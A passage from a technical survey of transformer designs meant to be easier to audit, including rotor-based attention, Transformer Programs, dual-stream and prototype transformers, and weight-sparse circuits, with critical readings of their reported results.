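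Larger layers have more invariants. For two tokens with two entries each, a single output satisfies four linear equations and one equation of degree four. With three entries per token and a score matrix of rank one, there are 10 linear equations, 45 quadratic ones and 10 cubic ones. Alexandr and colleagues explain where these equations come from in general, but could check that their list was complete only in small cases. If a function violates one of the equations, the layer cannot compute it, but a function that satisfies them all may still not correspond to any real weights.

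The main obstacle to using these results to audit a current language model is that they leave out softmax. Softmax weights are ratios of exponentials, so the outputs are no longer polynomials and have no finite list of coefficients to test. The results also leave out MLPs and the residual stream. Even if they covered all of these, an auditor would have to express the behaviour being audited as a polynomial, which is easy for arithmetic, but it is hard to see how to do this for flattery.

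### Algebra without a symmetry in language models

Text has no known counterpart to rotation. The closest may be swapping names. If "Mary" and "John" are swapped throughout a sentence, the right answer should change from one to the other. But an exactly equivariant model would have to treat all names alike, so it couldn't use the fact that "Mary" is usually a woman's name. Researchers have therefore used the algebra in language models without the symmetry.

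*Composing Linear Layers from Irreducibles* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2025) replaces the query, key and value matrices with rotors, the elements of a geometric algebra that perform rotations. A vector with 2,048 entries can be treated as a multivector built from 11 basis vectors, because such a multivector has 2¹¹ = 2,048 components.

1. Training learns a bivector, which has one number for each pair of basis vectors (55 in this case).
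2. An algorithm splits it into simple bivectors, each describing a rotation in a single plane.
3. Each simple bivector b becomes a rotor, cos‖b‖ + (sin‖b‖ / ‖b‖) b, and the product of these is the full rotor.
4. The layer multiplies the input by one rotor on the left and by the reverse of another on the right.

Pence and colleagues combine several such rotors, each acting on part of the vector. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, a language model from Meta, this reduces a query projection from 4,194,304 parameters to at most 896, and a key or value projection from 1,048,576 to at most 1,080.

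They fitted the rotors to approximate the original projections in one, two or three attention layers, and left most of the model unchanged. The table gives LLaMA's results. Log-perplexity measures prediction error on text, so lower is better.

| Test | Original | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web text (log-perplexity) | 3.151 | 3.261 | 3.285 | 3.428 |
| Penn Treebank news text (log-perplexity) | 3.260 | 3.327 | 3.392 | 3.442 |
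| ARC Challenge science questions (% correct) | 58.4 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 49.6 |
| HellaSwag sentence completion (% correct) | 41.0 | 39.3 | 34.9 | 37.5 |

With one layer replaced, the model assigned about 10% less probability to the correct next token on C4, a modest loss for such a large reduction. Rotors mostly did as well as other compression methods that use more parameters. Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a model from Alibaba, lost less than LLaMA on C4 but more on the two multiple-choice tests. With three layers replaced, its log-perplexity on C4 rose from 2.834 to 2.977, but its ARC score fell from 66.1% to 47.3%, while two of the other methods kept it near 61%. Its HellaSwag score fell from 55.0% to 6.9%, and the other methods did almost as badly. Pence and colleagues present the work as showing that the method is feasible, and they did not try to convert a whole model.

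Pence and colleagues mention interpretability as a motivation and a future direction, but they measured only perplexity and accuracy. There are reasons to doubt that rotors would help an auditor much. In GATr, a multivector stands for a point or a plane, whereas their multivectors are relabelled lists of activations whose entries have no geometric meaning. Knowing that a layer rotates the plane of the third and seventh basis vectors doesn't reveal which words or concepts the layer affects. The rotors don't guarantee symmetry either. *Soft Geometric Inductive Bias for Object Centric Dynamics* (2025) shows, for a related design, that multiplying by learned multivectors breaks equivariance. They also retrained each altered layer's dense output matrix, which may now do some of the computation attributed to the rotors.

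A fair test would measure whether people or automated tools can predict a rotor layer's behaviour better than that of a dense layer with the same accuracy. Until someone runs that test, the 896-parameter count is evidence that the layer is compact, but not that it is easier to understand.

Other researchers impose algebraic structure on attention for reasons unrelated to auditing. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel et al., 2025) keeps the softmax but changes how a head computes its scores. Ordinary heads compress tokens into short queries and keys, which loses information, and use as much computation on distant pairs of tokens as on neighbouring ones. One family of structured matrices lets a head compare tokens in more dimensions while keeping the computation manageable, and another devotes more computation to nearby tokens. With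 the same amount of computation, these heads outperformed standard attention on regression tasks with high-dimensional inputs, and the distance-dependent version also improved language modelling. The richer scores may make heads harder to audit, since comparing tokens in more dimensions allows attention to depend on them in more ways.

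## Transformers designed to be read: programs, separate channels and prototypes

Rotors made a language model's attention layers more compact without making them easier to read. Three other redesigns aim to make transformers easier to read. Transformer Programs turn a trained model into Python code. The Dual-Stream Transformer keeps attention outputs separate from MLP outputs. The Prototype Transformer replaces attention with a few dozen channels, which people then try to name.

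### From a trained model to Python code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, wanted a transformer that training can produce and a programmer can read. They took its operations from RASP, a programming language whose programs engineers can compile into transformer weights, and constrained the model so that conversion works in the other direction. The model has to obey three rules:

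1. The residual stream consists of named variables, each with its own dimensions. It starts with the token and its position, and every head or MLP adds a new variable without overwriting the old ones.
2. A head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned table pairs each query value with a single key value. The head finds the closest position that matches, or falls back on the first token if none does, and copies the value from there.
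3. An MLP combines two variables with a lookup table.

Some heads count the matching positions instead of copying from one. The output layer is less constrained and still sums ordinary learned weights to choose an answer.

Training can't make small adjustments to an all-or-nothing choice, so each choice starts as a weighted mixture of the options and moves toward a single option as training goes on. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most likely option for every choice and translate the result into Python.

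Their simplest program has two layers with one head each. It reads alternating letters and numbers, ending with a letter, and has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier. For "a 1 b 2 b 2 a" the answer is 1. The first head copies the previous token into a new variable:

| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head's output | – | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

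At the last "a", the second head attends to the position where the first head wrote "a". That position holds the "1", which the second head copies. Elhage and colleagues had to reverse-engineer this induction mechanism from an ordinary two-layer model, but here readers can see it in the code. The program answered every held-out test correctly.

The code also contains an odd rule for the first head, which points position 9 to position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm, because position 9 is the last one the model allows and no later token can read it. Behavioural tests would therefore never reveal the exception, but someone reading the code can spot it quickly.

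### Accuracy, length and names

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), of the AI company Martian, have since checked the method independently in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained 2,160 of these models on nine tasks, two of which, both on addition, came from a 2024 reproduction. The table shows the scores of the best programs from each group, in percent. A whole answer counts as correct only if every token in it is right.

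| Task | Tokens, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
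| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Add two numbers, with position hints | – | 91.52 | 39.66 |

The check confirms the original token accuracies, but these overstate how well the programs do on harder tasks. For example, an addition program that gets three quarters of its tokens right almost never gets the whole sum right.

These inputs are also short, at most 16 tokens for brackets and about eight for most other tasks. Friedman and colleagues found that ordinary transformers did better on most tasks. Both kinds of model got worse with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, but the programs got worse faster, and in the hardest setting they trailed by more than 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, since for many tasks a person can write a perfect program within the same rules.

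The constraint did not reduce performance on one language task, which was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The Transformer Program reached an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a method that gives each word its most common label. All three are small systems, and the two transformers were trained on about 14,000 sentences.

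The conversion guarantees that the code computes the same thing as the final, discrete model, but the code may still not make sense to a person. A sorting program with eight heads ran to about 300 lines, not counting the output weights, and sorted by rules of thumb. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling an early position and for a 4 when filling a later one.

Even the variables in the language program need interpretation. The program represents each word by four variables, each with 32 possible values. One value covers "at" and "In", so Friedman and colleagues describe a rule that uses this value as checking for a preceding preposition, but the value also covers "Saturday" and "match". The code specifies exactly which words have this value, while people added the label "preposition".

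### What the code helped explain

One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs had a perfect test score. Given seven copies of the number 4, it should output 7 at every position, but it output 6. Reading the code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but its output layer could only produce the answers 1 to 6 because 7 was never the correct answer in the training examples.

They added examples with larger counts and retrained the model from five random starts. All five versions answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. An ordinary transformer this small could be tested just as exhaustively, so the test didn't depend on the readable code. The code did provide the diagnosis, but it was incomplete. Another model with the same layout failed on 42 inputs before the change, and in 36 of them the highest count was 6, which was already among the available answers.

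The program for ranking tokens by frequency was much harder to read. It has 96 heads and MLPs and 2,145 lines of Python. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second answer to a head that correctly counts four 4s:

| Contribution to the second answer | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
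| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count is right, but the output layer's weights turn it into a penalty, mostly on the correct answer. Those weights are the only part of the program that training leaves as ordinary numbers, so some of the hard-to-read computation may have moved there. Nobody has tested for this possible displacement. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes like this one but didn't recover the program's whole ranking method.

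They also found that the extracted code may perform much worse than the model seemed to during training. Partway through training, one addition model with soft choices got 90.50% of whole answers right. The Python program extracted from it at that point got 14.16%, under a slightly different scoring rule. Further training with sharper choices brought the model only to 56.12%.

Automatic proof becomes too slow even on short inputs. On the task of counting equally frequent tokens, a logic solver took about 100 minutes to check every input of length seven. At length eight it hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 inputs instead.

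### Two streams and limited mixing

A Transformer Program gives up most of what attention normally does. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, propose a milder constraint. They split the residual stream into a token stream x_t and a context stream x_e, which add up to the usual vector. The token stream starts as the token's own vector, and only attention writes to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLPs write to it. Each layer does the following:

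x_t ← x_t + attention(queries and keys from x_t + x_e, values from x_t)

x_e ← x_e + MLP(x_t + x_e)

Because values come only from the token stream, an auditor can be sure that no head copies an MLP's output to another position, whatever the weights. An MLP can affect other positions only by changing which positions later heads attend to.

A stricter version freezes the token stream at its starting value and lets attention write to the context stream instead. Each value then depends on one token, which removes the problem Meister and colleagues raised about attention to mixed vectors, but only for the content a head copies. Queries and keys still depend on both streams, so a word with no attention weight can still influence which word the head selects.

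Kerce and Fox also limit how heads mix. They divide each vector into one block per head, then choose how freely a matrix can combine the blocks. The counts below are for one square matrix in a model with eight heads and a 512-dimensional stream.

| Mixing | What can pass between blocks | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | Whole blocks, scaled by one number for each pair of heads | 64 |
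| Dense | Anything | 262,144 |

Suppose two heads hold the blocks (1, 2) and (3, 4). Independent mixing can swap the entries of the first block to give (2, 1), but can't use the second block. Kronecker mixing can add half of the second block to the first, giving (2.5, 4), but can't swap entries. Dense mixing can do both. The swap is a counterexample to the hierarchy Kerce and Fox propose for these options, in which Kronecker mixing can approximate anything independent mixing can.

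The limits apply to the value and output matrices of attention and, optionally, to the MLPs. Queries and keys always use dense matrices.

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in the MLPs | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | about 8% |

Kerce and Fox recommend the Kronecker version, which they report is 2.5% worse than the dense model. That figure leaves out the effect of splitting the stream, because the dense model in this table already has two streams. In a separate comparison, the split raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3%. If the two effects add up, the recommended model is about 6% worse than an ordinary transformer.

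The measurements should be read with some caution. The Kronecker model with six heads has a loss of 2.48 in this comparison but 2.84 in a test of different numbers of heads, although the vocabulary size and number of passes through the data were the same. This gap is larger than any difference in the table. The paper also gives two model sizes, 29 million parameters in the abstract and about 23 million in the description of the experiments. Both sizes are very small, and the models were trained on grade-school teaching materials, which are probably easier to model than ordinary web text.

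### What removing a stream shows

To test whether the streams do different jobs, Kerce and Fox removed each one from a trained model.

| Change | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – |
| Set the token stream to zero | 3.89 | 36% |
| Replace the token stream with random word vectors | 3.65 | 28% |
| Set the context stream to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |

Kerce and Fox conclude that the token stream carries the essential content and the context stream refines it. The model clearly uses both, but the token stream contains the input words, so removing it would hurt performance under almost any division of work between the streams. Setting a stream to zero also has the usual weakness of zero ablation. Kerce and Fox add that replacing word vectors with random ones does more damage than zeros, which they take as evidence of meaningful structure in the stream, but in their own results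 the random vectors do less damage.

In another test, Kerce and Fox multiplied the attention scores by up to 16, so that each head put nearly all its weight on one token. The loss rose by 16% in the Kronecker model, 20% in the dense model and 27% in the independent model. They suggest that the models have therefore learned discrete algorithms. But the dense model's increase falls between the other two, so the result is little evidence about the effect of limited mixing.

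Kronecker mixing lets an auditor read exactly how strongly one head's block feeds into another. In a six-head model, each mixing matrix has 36 numbers. Kerce and Fox looked at these numbers and called head 0 a "routing hub" that gathers information from specialised heads. That label is an interpretation of the numbers, and they don't report changing the numbers to test whether the model behaves as the label implies.

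### Can an auditor switch off one habit?

In a companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) tried to control the tendency of language models to favour recent words. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", a model that relies on recency may connect "it" with the box, although Tim is more likely to have used the key. If separate heads handle recency and meaning, switching off the recency heads should not affect the preference for the key.

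They trained four models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The three relevant here are an ordinary transformer, a model with a frozen token stream and independent attention heads, and a more restricted version whose MLPs are also independent. They switched off the heads whose attention depended most on word order, then measured how much more attention the tool received than the container. Cohen's d expresses the change in this difference relative to the typical variation between prompts.

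| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Heads switched off | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 22.2 million | 1.81 | 3 | −0.298 |
| Frozen stream, independent attention | 18.5 million | 1.91 | 7 | −0.158 |
| Frozen stream, all independent | 13.4 million | 2.10 | 5 | −0.672 |

The paper's design scored −0.158 and the ordinary transformer scored −0.298, so the design reduced the damage by about half. The abstract instead compares −0.158 with "catastrophic entanglement in baselines" at −0.672, which makes the damage look about a quarter as large, but the −0.672 came from the over-restricted version of the paper's own design.

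Even that advantage is doubtful. Before the intervention, the separated model's preference for the tool was 0.0058, meaning the tool got about 0.6 percentage points more attention than the container. Afterwards the preference was 0.0008. It was tiny to begin with and fell by 86%, so it is hard to agree with Kerce and Fox that the model's handling of meaning "remains intact".

The separated design did somewhat better in a gentler test that switched off only the most order-dependent head. The separated model's preference rose by about 0.002, while the ordinary model's fell by about 0.008. But these numbers all measure attention, and the tests don't show whether the model's next words changed, so they are weak evidence that an auditor could control its behaviour.

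The separated model's best heads for linking pronouns to nouns were in the fourth and fifth of its six layers, while the ordinary model's were scattered. This would make them easier for an auditor to find, but would save little time because a model with 36 heads is quick to search. The separated model's best single head was hardly better than the ordinary model's, at 48.3% correct compared with 46.9%.

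Both papers come from the same two researchers, and no independent group appears to have published a check of either.

### Thirty-two channels instead of attention

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) removes attention. Its model, ProtoT, gives each layer 32 prototypes, which are learned vectors that each control one channel. Tokens can exchange information only through these channels.

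1. Each token divides its contribution among the 32 channels. Its share in channel k, written w_k, comes from a softmax over the dot products between the token's vector and the prototypes, so the shares sum to 1.
2. Each channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens wrote to it. Older tokens count less, at a rate β_k that the channel learns.
3. The current token compares itself with the prototypes again and reads from the channels in proportion to the result.

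At position i, channel k contains

Σ β_k^(i−j) w_k(j) v_j / Σ β_k^(i−j) w_k(j)

where both sums run over the earlier positions j, and v_j is the value that token j provides. Take the word after "Mary met John" and a channel for people in which β is 0.5:

| Token | Share written to the channel | Discount for age | Product | Part of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.1125 | 21% |
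| met | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 5% |
| John | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 74% |

ProtoT gives an auditor less to read. For 512 tokens, one layer has 32,768 reading and writing weights, while an attention layer with four heads has 525,312 edges. The learned rate also shows how long each channel retains information, and channels that forget quickly tend to handle punctuation and common function words.

The architecture guarantees this bottleneck, but every earlier token still contributes something to every channel, because the shares come from a softmax. The architecture also doesn't assign topics to channels, but Yordanov and colleagues argue that training will tend to do so, because a channel that averaged two unrelated topics would blur them.

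### How a prototype came to mean "woman"

To identify the channels' themes after training, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten texts that most strongly activated each prototype, along with the most active words in each text. They used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, to name the main theme, rate how clearly it stood out and count the unrelated themes. They did the same for an ordinary transformer modelled on Meta's LLaMA, using both its attention heads and features from a sparse autoencoder.

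| What GPT-5.1 rated | Clarity of main theme (1–10) | Unrelated themes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.52 | 3.86 |
| Autoencoder features with the highest variance | 5.91 | 4.33 |
| Autoencoder features that fire most often | 5.52 | 4.68 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| Null baseline | 3.20 | 6.97 |

ProtoT has the best scores, but the average prototype had almost four unrelated themes in its ten strongest texts. GPT-5.1 was shown only strong activations, a weakness that also made the ratings of SoLU neurons unreliable, and it didn't have to predict activations on new texts. Yordanov and colleagues advise treating the labels as approximations.

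The editing tests are better evidence because they intervene on the model. One prototype in layer 9 responded to texts about women. Yordanov and colleagues disabled it, either by blocking its channel or by replacing its parameters with random values, and measured the probability of related words in test sentences. They repeated this for other concepts.

| Target word | Largest fall in probability | Average fall | Largest rise in perplexity |
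|---|---|---|---|
| women | 16.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| girls | 10.7% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| COVID | 22.0% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| New Zealand | 21.5% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| mental | 2.2% | 0.7% | none |

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, barely changed in most cases, so the edits did little general damage. Disabling a prototype that partly represented men raised the probability of "women" by up to 17%, while a gender-neutral control had almost no effect. These prototypes influence the words their labels suggest, but the average effects are small. Most of the model's information about women must therefore be stored elsewhere, and an auditor couldn't remove the concept by deleting its prototype.

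Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They took pairs of sentences that differed by a typo, a synonym or some other harmless change, and forced the second sentence to use the first one's reading and writing weights. If those weights explained why the predictions differed, the difference should have shrunk a lot. It fell from 0.398 to 0.322 for punctuation, but only from 0.113 to 0.109 for synonyms and from 0.417 to 0.415 for abbreviations. Most of the difference therefore came from elsewhere, such as the content of the channels or the MLPs, which ProtoT leaves unconstrained.

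### What the bottleneck costs

The largest models had 12 layers and were trained on 250 million tokens of educational web text. Yordanov and colleagues compared ProtoT with the LLaMA-style transformer and with Mamba and DeltaNet, two designs whose computation, like ProtoT's, grows in proportion to text length. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks. The Elo rating is based on a language model's comparisons of pairs of generated texts.

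| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1,042 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1,021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

ProtoT's perplexity is 14% higher than the transformer's, although the judge preferred its writing. In smaller models, extending the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the transformer's perplexity from 62.7 to 61.9 but raised ProtoT's from 80.7 to 83.0. Doubling the width of the stream lowered ProtoT's perplexity to about 70, which suggests that its channels were too narrow to hold the information from a long text. Designers could widen the channels further, but each one would then have room for more content not covered by its label.

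*Prototype Transformer* passed peer review at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but no outside group seems to have retrained the model or repeated the edits.

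## Transformers trained with almost all weights set to zero

Transformer Programs, the Dual-Stream Transformer and the Prototype Transformer all change how tokens exchange information. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept GPT-2's architecture almost unchanged and restricted the weights instead. They described the resulting models in November 2025 and published the work at ICML in 2026. In the sparsest of them, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

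Each neuron in a dense model connects to thousands of others, so training can easily spread a concept over many neurons. Setting almost all weights to zero leaves each neuron with only a handful of connections, which makes it less able to contribute to several computations at once.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and all of them learned from Python code. Each training step ends with an extra operation:

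1. The training algorithm updates all the weights as usual.
2. In every weight matrix, the entries with the largest magnitudes stay and the rest become zero.

If only two entries of a matrix may be nonzero, and its entries after an update are (0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −0.7), it becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to replace one of the kept weights. The models start out dense, and the permitted share of nonzero weights shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues also mildly limit activations, keeping about one in four.

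One component is exempt from the sparsity rule. It is a dense table that records how strongly each token predicts the next, and the model adds the matching row to its final logits. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning. Its purpose is to move common token pairs into a part of the model that anyone can read, so they don't take up space in the MLPs and attention heads.

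### From a sparse model to a circuit

Even a sparse model is too large to read in full, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks and looked for the part of the model that does each one. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds text or a set and continue with an operation that suits that type.

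Each node in these circuits is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one residual-stream channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. By comparison, each node in the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a whole attention head, so that circuit doesn't explain anything inside the head.

To find a circuit, the pruning algorithm gives every node an on-off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at the average over the training text. The algorithm then adjusts the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

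This search is powerful, and Gao and colleagues run it 256 times for each model and task to find the best settings. Afterwards they rescale and shift the circuit's logits, but say it's unclear whether this last correction is principled.

### Sixteen times smaller, counted in edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss. Bai and Ma's study of CRATE lacked this control. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance.

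The main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours a model with few nonzero weights. Suppose ten channels feed ten neurons. In a dense model, these 20 nodes have 100 edges. If each neuron keeps only two connections, they have 20 edges, and the circuit looks five times smaller even though it has the same number of nodes.

Weight and node counts can even move in opposite directions, as Zhang (2026) found for image models in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained vision transformer's weights, retrained the rest, and extracted circuits for 100 image classes. These circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the original model's after 70% removal, and about 9 times fewer after 90%. But they contained slightly more nodes. The original model's circuits averaged 15.0% of all nodes, and the pruned models' circuits averaged 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points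 more.

Zhang's models were dense when they learned the task and kept at least 10% of their weights, so this doesn't refute the results for language models trained under a much tighter limit. But it does mean a low edge count can't establish that a model uses fewer parts. Fewer edges still help an auditor, who has to explain each connection.

Widening a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, easing the trade-off between interpretability and capability. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

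### Closing a string

The smallest circuit they explain in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It handles code such as `print("hello`, where the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token.

1. In the first layer, one MLP neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. Its query is constant, so it attends to the token with the largest key, which is the opening mark.
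3. The head copies the value to the last token, where it raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the scaled attention scores are 5 for the opening mark and 0 for "hello". The softmax converts these scores to weights of 0.993 and 0.007. If the values are 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for "hello", the head outputs 0.993 or −0.993, and the sign determines the answer.

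OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes these connections as both sufficient and necessary, meaning that the circuit works without the rest of the model and that removing it makes the model fail. To test sufficiency, the other nodes are frozen at their averages, which is a weaker condition than removing them entirely.

The circuit's small number of outside connections is more impressive than its small size. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges in total, 9 of which are in the circuit, whereas a single neuron in a dense model would have thousands. An auditor who wants to know what else could affect the closing mark through these components can check the other 32 edges by hand.

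Some nodes keep the same meaning outside the task. Throughout the training text, one output channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example and that other nodes are less clear-cut. They chose the three tasks for manual study because the circuits looked simple, and spent roughly a day on each.

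### Counting brackets, and fooling the counter

Another task asks whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The model has to know whether it is inside a flat list or a list within a list, and its method is crude:

1. A value channel in one attention head responds to opening brackets.
2. The head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, so its output is the average of that signal. Gao and colleagues interpret this number as the nesting depth.
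3. A head in a later layer uses the depth as its query. If the depth is high enough, the head writes a signal for two closing brackets. Otherwise nearly all its attention goes to a sink, a learned option to attend to nothing.

The circuit uses an average rather than a count, so an auditor who has read it can predict how it will go wrong. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the later head responds to averages above 0.2. These invented cases show two ways to make the circuit fail.

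| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues tried both tricks. A code comment with unmatched brackets led the model to close a flat list twice, and the unpruned model closed a long nested list only once. The error on long lists varied with the strength of the depth signal, as expected from the circuit.

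This is the paper's best evidence that one of its explanations is true of the model, because it concerns inputs that weren't used in pruning and behaviour that a correct algorithm wouldn't show. It resembles Wang and colleagues' prediction about a second "Mary", but here the explanation also accounts for the size of the effect.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so studying the sparse model had revealed a weakness in unconstrained models, which would be a valuable use for it. The shared failure doesn't establish that the dense models also average their brackets, since they might fail for some other reason.

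The simple description leaves out some of what the model does. The six channels it describes have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues omit a further 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 edges. They also found that attention in the next layer writes almost the same depth signal. They removed this copy and strengthened the original to compensate, but warned that such rescaling can hide superposition. As a check, they replaced the copy with a multiple of the original, which raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, whereas deleting the copy raised it by 0.004. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples from the task.

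The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds text or a set. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the name appears again, a head in a later layer uses it to find that place and copy back the type. Gao and colleagues call this account partial. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

### What sparse training costs

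Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they can't easily skip zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it. In a forum post, leogao says developers are unlikely ever to train frontier models this way, and describes the goal as a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

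Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the same training rule to models that predict steps in mathematical proofs and have about 416 million parameters. But it sets at most 90% of the weights to zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero, and its example circuits come from models with 75% of the weights set to zero.

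Superposition also remains, though much less than in dense models. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little sharing may be most efficient for a model, in which case a tighter limit on weights wouldn't remove it. Another possible explanation is that their models are too narrow, since they have thousands of neurons per layer, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features.

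Many nodes carry information in how strongly they respond as well as in whether they respond, so an auditor has to explain both. For example, the depth signal in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. To measure the problem, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and checked how much performance suffered. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights tended to tolerate this better. Smaller circuits, which are also a sign of interpretability, came from having fewer nonzero weights instead.

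### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models might help explain dense ones even if they take too much compute to use themselves. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected them with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP step. Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

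Training rewards accurate translation at each bridge. It also runs hybrids of the two models and rewards predictions that match the dense model's. In each hybrid, one model computes the early layers, and a bridge translates the result for the other model, which computes the rest. The hybrids switch models only once, although the layers could be mixed in many more ways.

In the first test, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string and added the translated change that would switch this channel from "double" to "single". The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they edited a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction moved in the intended direction, but less steeply.

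Both models had four layers, and the researchers picked one node by hand in each test, so these are early results, as they acknowledge. The edits show that the bridges can find a direction in the dense model that affects the intended behaviour, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps as the sparse circuit. The two kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts, which is some indirect evidence that they resemble each other.

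### Drori's replication

Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori reports that most of them worked but questions whether the circuits describe the models.

Drori trained two-layer models with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero on simple English stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of them had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

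This replication counts nodes, so the advantage isn't just an artifact of counting edges. However, the comparison is less well controlled because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights.

The original pruning froze discarded nodes at their averages. Drori set them to zero instead, a change that matters for everything that follows. Drori did this because it usually gave much smaller circuits, which surprised one commenter who had generally found the opposite.

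The resulting circuits looked easy to read, but they failed four tests of faithfulness.

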